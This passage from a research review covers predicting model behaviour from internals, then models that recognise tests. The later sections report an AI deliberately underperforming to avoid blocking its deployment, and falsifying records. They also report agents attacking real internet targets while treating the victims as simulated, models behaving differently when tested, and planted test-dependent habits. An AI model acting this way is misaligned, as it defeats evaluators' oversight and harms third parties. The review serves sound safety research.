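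This score's rank correlation with accuracy on the new style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on familiar styles. Part of the score's success may reflect the training method, since networks trained by the same method tended to have similar scores and accuracy. The score also requires variety in the training data. With only one training style, there was nothing to compare, and the correlation fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52 across three sets of images.

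### Predictive heads that work against the rule

A head whose presence predicts that a network follows the nesting rule may not help the network do so. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a network attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases any focus on violations. As expected, this ablation reduced the number of nesting answers in networks with heads that detected violations on the new strings. But the number rose in networks with heads that acted as sign-matchers on the new strings, so these heads had worked against the nesting rule even though they were more common in networks that followed it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

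These results group the heads by their behavior on the new strings, but the predictions relied on their behavior on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to detecting violations on the new ones, so someone who inferred a sign-matching head's job from familiar strings would often have been wrong about its job on new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce nesting answers for both types, so it would be wrong to conclude that the heads used for prediction generally suppressed the rule.

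The effect of ablation on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the size of its effect on a network's familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the new ones, partly because accuracy on familiar strings changed so little. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

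They repeated the study with 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" whether the model moves the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Moving the first auxiliary in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" In training, the models saw only sentences like the first, for which both rules give the same question.

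In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. The published precision and recall imply that about 45 of those 59 favored the main auxiliary in new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head. The difference is real but modest, since guessing "main auxiliary" for every model would have been right two-thirds of the time. This is expected, because the main auxiliary was also the first one in every familiar sentence, so a head that selected the first auxiliary would have met the definition too. Ablating these heads changed the models' behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

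A hierarchical head is therefore more like the rainfall that predicts where a tree grows than the insect that limits it. It may predict well among networks trained on the same data in similar ways, but nobody knows whether the association would hold under a different kind of training. Li and colleagues accept this and compare their method to genetics, where a study can link red hair to response to painkillers without showing that one causes the other. They argue that a good prediction is valuable in itself. Causal features may still be safer where researchers can find them, and in tests on language models they have predicted errors better than non-causal ones.

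An explanation can also stop matching the network on new inputs because it leaves too much out. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to match 20 types of bracket, then simplified part of each network using common methods for making activations easier to interpret. One simplification kept only four dimensions of the activations that guide a head's attention. The simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often gave different answers on new arrangements, where the original still did almost perfectly. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so a person relying on it would have overestimated how well the real network handled them.

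### How researchers recovered an algorithm for addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to recover a network's whole algorithm. It studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

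Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They separated the waves by frequency and found that the finished network relied on only five. For each frequency *k*, it places a number *a* on a circle by computing the cosine and sine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It then combines the two inputs according to a school trigonometry identity:

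cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)).

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

A single wave would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, one of the five the network used, an answer that is off by 8 is almost one full turn away from the correct one, so it scores 0.998 while the correct answer scores 1. Two of the other four waves also raise that wrong answer's score, but the remaining two lower it. If all five waves were weighted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

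Ablation supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network clearly worse, but removing everything except those five cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70 percent, so the rest seems to have been noise.

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training with two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before an abrupt change in behavior. The first was the network's loss when they kept only those frequencies, and the second was its loss on the training examples when they removed them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy on pairs outside the training set hardly changed, but the first loss began to fall and the second rose. The network was therefore coming to depend on the circular algorithm even for pairs it had already memorized. Accuracy on new pairs jumped afterward, as weight decay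 removed what was left of the memorized solution.

These measures could not have served as a forecast, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, which did not yet exist at pass 5,000. They also say that they had no way to predict when the jump would come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

### What later work changed

Researchers have since looked for measures that apply to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that even modular multiplication needs a different indicator from modular addition. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) used a measure that doesn't depend on the algorithm. Starting from the same weights each time, Xu updates the network on two batches of training data in both orders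 and measures how far apart the resulting weights are.

On a parentheses task and a task that translates commands into actions, this difference rose sharply before the jump in all 26 runs that had both a jump and a detectable rise. For the command task, Xu also fitted a curve that relates the time of the warning to the time of the jump. For a run that jumps at step 10,000, the curve puts the warning at about step 2,200. The measure therefore gives some guidance about timing, but the curve is based on only 11 runs, and the measure doesn't identify what the network is learning. Because nearly every run eventually generalized, the experiments provide little evidence about how often the warning would be false.

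*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also changed the account of the addition algorithm, reporting that small changes to a network's design led it to a different method. In the original "clock" method, the network adds the two angles. In the "pizza" method, it finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle and uses the direction of that midpoint from the center. This fails when the points are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then at the center and has no direction. Zhong and colleagues reduced one network to a single circle and found that its accuracy did drop to zero for certain differences between the two inputs. The proposed mechanism correctly indicated where errors would occur, but only in this altered network. The full network uses several circles, so when one fails, the others can still produce the right answer.

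Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later found that the two methods were not really separate (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025). They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found the same midpoint geometry in both types. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Their results still support the circles and the small set of frequencies in the original account, but not its description of how the network combines its two inputs, even though that account had passed several ablation tests.

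An attempt to extend the original account to other tasks was less successful. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that one group generalized it to networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list, and that another group then found a different kind of circuit in networks trained under identical conditions. McCracken and colleagues' own, more abstract account has passed one test of prediction, though the test concerned the networks' internals rather than their answers. The account implied that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and they confirmed this on clocks of many sizes.

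### Limits of toy tasks

The addition network's only possible inputs were the 12,769 pairs, so it could not be tested on the kind of new input that matters for a deployed AI. The parentheses networks were tested on new kinds of input, but Li and colleagues had designed the two rules, so they knew what sort of head to look for and which strings would separate the rules. They could check their answer in seconds by running those strings. A developer who already knew which inputs would separate a language model's possible rules could usually try them too. Internal evidence would be most useful when nobody has thought of the right inputs, and these experiments did not test that case.

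Li and colleagues also had hundreds of networks to compare. An AUC of 0.73 measures how well heads rank networks within such a group, but a developer usually has one large model and needs to know what it will do. The largest parentheses network had about 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues expect that in larger models, single heads will have less distinct roles and random differences between training runs will matter less.

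Grokking may be unusual. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in large-scale training, performance on new examples normally improves along with performance on the training data. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay in generalization disappeared when they gave their networks enough examples. But *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes a similar lag in a language model, and tracks it through changes in the routes that already memorized examples take through the network. Even if that measure proves reliable, it would show a developer only that a model had started to generalize, not which of several possible rules it had learned.

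## Predicting a language model's errors from its internals

Researchers know the mechanisms behind only a few of language models' abilities. For those abilities, they can test whether knowing the mechanism helps predict which unfamiliar questions a model will get wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

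The researchers used five tasks. In the first, the model reads that two people were working together and one decided to give something away, and it has to name the other. In the second, it says whether a price lies between two others. In the third, it completes a list of cities and their countries. In the fourth, it answers multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In the fifth, it is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and a user asks which book a passage comes from. The model passes if it doesn't reveal the answer.

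For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in two ways that left the task the same, such as writing people's names in Chinese or using a different currency. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, by 1 to 27 percentage points. They then compared several methods of predicting which answers were wrong, each set up using only the original prompts.

Two of these methods are standard and require no knowledge of how the model does the task. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words of its own answer. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt.

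### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

The third method, counterfactual simulation, does require it. In the task with two people, earlier research had found that a model computes whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned, then outputs the name in that position. Huang and colleagues located this position signal in Llama by searching for a part of the activations that had the expected effect on the answer when they swapped it between prompts.

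Suppose the test prompt mentions Carol and then Dave, and Dave decides to give away a book. The right answer is Carol, the name mentioned first. To check whether the model has encoded "first", the researchers take another prompt that it has already answered correctly. That prompt mentions Alice and then Ben, and Alice gives something away, so the answer is Ben. They run the model on this prompt but replace its position signal with the one from the test prompt. If that signal means "first", the model should now answer Alice, even though the right answer is still Ben. They repeat the swap with many other prompts. The more often it produces the expected name, the more likely the model's answer to the test prompt was correct.

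The table gives AUCs for seven of the ten changes. The number before each arrow is for familiar prompts, and the number after it is for changed prompts. Confidence and counterfactual simulation each had several versions, and the table uses the best one in each case.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, names in Chinese | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | above 0.99 → above 0.99 |
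| Prices, different currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Cities, examples all from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Exam, new labels for the options | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| Exam, misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, question rephrased | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

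Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. The exceptions were exam questions with new option labels, where the ordinary probe was better, and longer Harry Potter passages, where confidence was better. Counterfactual simulation had no consistent advantage on familiar prompts, and the ordinary probe was clearly better for prices until the currency changed.

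The method did best on the two tasks whose mechanism researchers knew well, the ones about people and prices, and it also did well on cities. For the exam, they knew only how models pick a lettered option, not how they solve a problem in algebra or international law. But the near-perfect scores for the task with two people may make the method look better than it is. To know which name a swap should produce, the researchers have to infer the right position from either the test prompt or the model's answer. Inferring it from the prompt means solving the task, and anyone who has solved the task can check the model's answer without the method.

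As with the trees abroad, the gap between methods appeared only when conditions had changed a lot. In the city task, Huang and colleagues first showed the model two completed examples, both from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 percent, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both predicted its errors with an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.74, while the AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

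Part of the advantage came from knowing where the mechanism stores its key signal. Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe at that location, and it beat the ordinary probe at the end of the prompt on all six changes to the tasks about people, prices and cities. When they rephrased the task with two people as a story, for example, the AUC rose from 0.44, which is worse than guessing, to 0.67. On the exam and Harry Potter tasks the two probes were practically the same, because the key signal there is at the end of the prompt. The causal features held up better in these tasks, although a feature can predict well without being causal, as Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*. Bouchet and colleagues' advice to ecologists, to inform correlative models with established mechanisms, would have worked here too.

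Counterfactual simulation also needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare. However, it can judge an answer only after the model has given it, and it requires many extra runs. Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

When errors are rare, even a detector with a good AUC can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gets 3 percent of its answers wrong, and a detector catches 90 percent of the errors while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it will flag 27 errors and 97 correct answers, so nearly four out of five alarms will be false.

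These tests also measure whether an answer is correct, not whether it does harm, and a correct answer to a request for help with a crime may be harmful. The Harry Potter task comes closest to a safety problem because the model has to withhold something it knows. On that task, the method lost one comparison and narrowly won another.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

Counterfactual simulation can detect that the mechanism behind correct answers has broken down, but it doesn't explain what produces the wrong ones. A circuit for the task should explain both. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the models they come from.

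Zhang and colleagues' main example was the task with two people, this time in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers had built a circuit for this task by hand from 26 attention heads, and it is one of the best known in the field. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three circuits found by automated methods. For each circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with averages (a form of ablation) and recorded which of the two names the circuit ranked higher.

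The circuits matched GPT-2's answer 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the time when it was right but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that didn't reproduce an error gave the right answer. The hand-built circuit did so in about 85 percent of the cases that GPT-2 got wrong.

The usual measures of a circuit's quality barely reflect whether it can predict a model's errors. GPT-2 got only 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrong, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time but predict none of its errors, on these prompts or new ones. A good average score on a task is therefore weak evidence that a circuit can predict failure, even on familiar prompts.

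The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits tend to reproduce them less well than correct answers. Google's Gemma-2 model answered 38 percent of the hard science questions used to find the circuit incorrectly, yet a circuit that kept 1 percent of the connections reproduced 80 percent of the model's correct choices and only 54 percent of its wrong ones. Models also tend to favor their chosen answer by a smaller margin when they are wrong, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can more easily change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank or reversed, but the gap on the GPT-2 task remained. In one exception, on a task of completing code documentation, an automated circuit reproduced 69 percent of a small model's errors and 66 percent of its correct answers.

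Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the hand-built circuit that would make it reproduce more errors when restored at particular words. They chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong, the additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Random sets of additions of the same size reproduced at most 41 percent of the errors, and biasing the circuit toward the wrong name reproduced 20 percent.

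Some of the missing influences had nothing to do with the names. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads picked up from the object being given, such as a bone, with what the heads would have picked up from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The object should not affect who receives it, and the original circuit left this influence out. The shorebird population models that omitted the area of mudflat had a similar flaw, since the missing factor made little difference in some cases but a large difference in others.

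The larger circuit is still partly a curve fit, because Zhang and colleagues chose the additions to reproduce known errors. They tested the additions on new prompts generated from the same templates, so they don't know whether the circuit would reproduce errors on a different kind of prompt. They recommend that researchers report a circuit's agreement with the model separately for right and wrong answers, and they consider reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

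### Certified circuits

A circuit can also depend on which examples a researcher happened to use to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a way to remove the parts that depend on this choice. They randomly delete about 60 percent of a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and find a circuit using the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions and keep only the components that appear in almost every circuit.

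A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that a few changes to the original set of examples would not alter which components are selected for the circuit. In the main image experiments, the guarantee covers a single change, such as adding, removing or replacing one photograph. With larger sets of examples, it can cover up to 59 changes. It does not cover how the circuit behaves on new pictures.

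Anani and colleagues tested that separately by using ordinary photographs to find circuits, then trying the circuits on several unusual collections. One of these, ImageNet-A, consists of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify. The full network recognized 7 percent of the ImageNet-A photographs, ordinary circuits 60 percent, and certified circuits 94 percent.

Anani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the certified circuits capture the concept itself, without misleading cues such as a bird that often appears near crocodiles. That may be right, but the test was lenient. They tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100 percent. They also reported each circuit's score at the size that worked best on the collection being tested.

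A circuit that recognizes 94 percent of the pictures is a very bad guide to a network that recognizes 7 percent. The two can agree on at most about 13 percent of the pictures, even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong. The certified circuit also outperformed the full model on a harder version of the GPT-2 task, with 91 percent accuracy on new kinds of prompts compared with the full model's 79 percent. The circuits still recognized crocodiles and names well in the new conditions, but predicting the full networks' failures would have required the components that certification removed.

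### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

Some tasks may have no single mechanism for a circuit to capture. The small addition network relied on one general method, placing numbers on circles. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that larger language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and each raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern.

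For example, a model might add 47 and 36 using one neuron that favors answers in the eighties and another that favors answers ending in 3. Only 83 gets support from both. If the second neuron fails to respond to another pair that sums to 83, the model will still favor the eighties but may choose the wrong last digit.

Someone who believes a language model has learned the method of arithmetic taught in school will expect it to handle all pairs of numbers of the same length equally well. If the model instead uses many overlapping rules of thumb, it may fail on scattered pairs where too few of them apply, and a researcher would have to know most of the rules to predict which pairs those are. Zhang and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues traced errors to weaker support for the correct answer, so a researcher might try to forecast errors by adding up the support for each answer on untested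 pairs.

### An illusion that confuses a character counter

A mechanism can be most useful when it suggests a failure that nobody would have thought to test for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

Some documents, such as old emails, have lines of limited width. A model continuing such a document has to predict where each line ends, even though it receives the text as a sequence of numbered chunks, not as a page. In one test, lines were at most 50 characters long, and the current line had reached 42 with the words "also called". The model continued the line when the next word was "tin", which would bring it to 46 characters, but started a new line when the next word was "aluminum", which would bring it to 51.

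Gurnee and colleagues worked out how the model decides when to break a line. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and similarly tracks the lengths of earlier lines. Attention heads compare the two to estimate how many characters are left, and the model then compares that estimate with the length of the word it predicts next. The model represents the running count as a position along a curve in its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

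Gurnee and colleagues then used the mechanism to design inputs that would cause the model to make errors, which they call visual illusions. The counting heads normally find the start of the current line by attending to the last line break. In ordinary text, they also sometimes attend to the symbol @@, which marks the start of a section in records of changes to computer code. This suggested that @@ would draw their attention away from the line break in an ordinary sentence too. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the passage about aluminum, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the other pairs of characters they tried had a smaller effect.

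This is close to what ecologists want from a mechanistic model. The mechanism pointed to a specific failure that ordinary tests would probably have missed, because a tester who knew only the model's line-breaking record would have had no reason to try @@. But it is one harmless failure in a task that models do very well, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that this sort of analysis takes a lot of researchers' time and is harder for concepts less tidy than a count.

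### Probes when the inputs change

Most safety monitoring that uses a model's internals relies on probes, which take much less work than figuring out a mechanism. But a probe trained on one kind of text may not work on another.

Probes built on sparse autoencoder features seemed likely to transfer better, because a feature that responds to a recognizable concept should be less likely to depend on a coincidence in the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on more than 100 datasets, in four situations where probes tend to do poorly: little data, unbalanced data, wrong labels, and a difference between the training and test inputs. These probes sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement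 over using the ordinary methods alone.

The disappointing test, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes limited to about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. One possible reason is that so few features leave out part of what the ordinary probe uses.

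Ordinary probes don't always transfer well. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect attempts to use Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. Existing designs had trouble moving from short inputs to long ones. If a probe averages its evidence over a whole document, for example, one dangerous paragraph in a hundred pages will barely change the result. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that respond to the strongest evidence instead, which fixed the problem with length. They also had to train on more varied data to handle long conversations and deliberate attempts to evade detection. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. A better understanding of how probes combine evidence helped, but so did the more varied data, which left fewer conditions new to the probes. Broader data is also the usual remedy for a correlative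 model in ecology.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for probes that detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which something could go seriously wrong. The probes were trained on artificial conversations, and their average AUC on varied real-world data was above 0.91. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models instructed or trained to do the same job.

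These monitoring probes classify the text a model is reading, for example by whether the user wants to attack a computer. A probe can identify a dangerous request perfectly and still give no indication of whether the model will comply, so its success off-distribution is only indirect evidence about whether probes can predict a model's behavior.

### Reading activations or reading the transcript

Huang and colleagues compared internal methods with a model's confidence, but a developer can also read what the model wrote and think about why. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations add anything to what a developer can learn this way.

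One study ran several models mainly on real user conversations and had an AI agent look for odd behavior. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short animation program, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. The agent suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The agent ran between 5 and 15 such experiments for each behavior.

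This gave Karvonen and colleagues a large set of questions with known answers. They showed another AI, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, or a language model trained to describe activations in words.

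None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it didn't change when Karvonen and colleagues had another AI search overnight for better ways to use the tools. All three tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted a hidden behavior in a model.

The tools sometimes revealed something relevant. For the animation program, one reported that the model was probably thinking of a random integer between the minimum and maximum, which helped the predictor. Other outputs missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but almost never connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behavior in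 only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

This is among the most direct evidence on whether internals help predict a language model's response to new inputs, and it is unfavorable. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, though, because Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them. They set this rule because a predictor that could change activations might come close to running the experiment itself. The rule excludes the kind of swap used in counterfactual simulation and the interventions that Gurnee and colleagues used to confirm how Claude counts characters. The predictors therefore had descriptions of the activity but no tested account of what it does. Most of the behaviors were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and deception might leave clearer traces.

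Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety reports for new models, for example to support a claim that a model believed it had permission for something it did. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief, which is a prediction about an untried condition. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They still think the tools can be valuable for detecting internal states directly, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested.

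A purely behavioral method did better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of the experiments, so that each learned to predict whether an edit would change its own answer. Both improved substantially, including on a kind of test absent from their training, in which researchers add a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and ask the model whether removing it would change the answer. The trained models are phenomenological predictors, fitted to records of what happened when someone edited a prompt. They may have transferred to the new test partly because those records covered thousands of behaviors with different causes, and because each record came from an experiment in which researchers changed the conditions.

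## Models that recognize tests and models with planted behavior

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, that recognition makes the test different from ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the risky situations it takes to be real, but in only 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will see misbehavior in 2.8 percent of them. In ordinary use, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate in risky situations will be close to 10 percent. More varied tests help only if the model fails to recognize some of them.

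How often a model says it suspects a test varies a lot with the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, describes an automated auditor, an AI that acts out scenarios with the model. The model voiced suspicion in about 13 percent of the auditor's transcripts, but more than 80 percent of the time in a set of 100 scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6 percent of its own tests, compared with 3.5 percent for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. When the institute asked the new model to sort tests from real use, however, it did about as well as earlier models, so it had become more likely to mention tests without clearly getting better at recognizing them.

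Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tested the same model, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognizing the tests. The next month, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model remarked on the tests so often that the company did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations.

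A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) built probes to distinguish tests from real use in 11 fairly small models. The probes generally did better than the models' own answers. In one model with 3 billion weights, the best probe had an AUC of 0.79, while the model's answers were right 47.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported that such awareness grows steadily with a model's size. Manek's probes instead did worse on larger models in one family, and in another their accuracy both rose and fell as size increased.

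### One added sentence

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how models' answers change when a prompt openly mentions a test. Twenty models from 13 developers played a national leader deciding whether to go to war to change another government's policy. Each scenario described five factors as low or high (the probability of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost), which gave 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the beginning of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

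Average willingness fell by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29. It fell in all 20 models, by between 5.41 and 26.77 points.

An evaluator could not correct for this by adding 13 points to every score, because the sentence also changed how the factors affected the answers. The probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 when it was added. The sentence mainly weakened the effect of the reasons for war, and did not clearly make the models as a group give civilians more weight. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the effect of civilian victims had hardly changed, while the effect of success had shrunk by about a third and the effect of support at home by half. A curve fitted to the answers given under test would therefore be wrong in shape as well as height.

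The added sentence may have worked partly as an instruction, since it indicates what kind of answer the tester wants. Chupilkin did not separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values", and a control sentence that mentioned human values but no test would have helped to do so. Most safety tests don't tell the model so bluntly that it is being tested, so 13 points is not an estimate of the bias in an ordinary evaluation.

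### When recognizing a test makes behavior worse

In *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind challenge the common assumption that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

Results from OpenAI also suggest that the effect can go either way. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya counted how often the company's o3 model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor its work. They compared a version from partway through training with the released model. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. Reasoning about grading and monitoring rose from 23.5 percent of responses in the earlier version to 54.5 percent in the released model, and misaligned actions, here deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.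 In another test, which tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In both tests, the version that reasoned less about grading and monitoring behaved better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about grading in the second test or only stopped writing about it.

How recognizing a test changes a model's behavior may depend on what the model infers the tester wants. A model that recognizes a safety test may infer that it should refuse. It may also infer, wrongly, that the tester wants it to follow every instruction, or that its actions have no real consequences.

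The last of these mistakes can be dangerous. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, a 2026 essay, discusses two separately reported incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during tests of their hacking ability. The agents sometimes appeared to treat parts of their surroundings, including the people they were attacking, as simulated. Anthropic blamed its incidents more on the test setup and its own operations than on the model's alignment. The essay expresses doubt that the agents honestly believed they were in a simulation. If they did, the belief made them behave worse, and the essay argues that a consistent tendency to form convenient beliefs against strong evidence should still count as an alignment failure.

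### Suppressing recognition from the inside

If researchers could switch off a model's recognition of tests, they might learn before deployment how it will behave in use. They usually try to do this by steering. They find a pattern of activity associated with tests, often called a vector, and add it to or subtract it from the model's activations as it runs.

Steering is easiest to judge when researchers already know how the model behaves in use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda created such a case by training a language model to write type hints in tests but not in ordinary use. Type hints are harmless notes about the kind of data that a piece of code handles. The researchers first trained the model on documents that said it had this habit and that a particular cue was a sure sign of a test. They then trained it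 to write type hints in test settings. When they steered the finished model away from recognizing tests, it wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even with the cue present.

This result is convincing partly because Hua and colleagues derived the vector from the model before its extra training, so the vector could not have encoded the planted habit. Type hints also have nothing to do with ethics, so the vector is unlikely to have worked by making the model behave less ethically. But the researchers planted the connection between tests and behavior, and a connection that develops in ordinary training may be harder to isolate.

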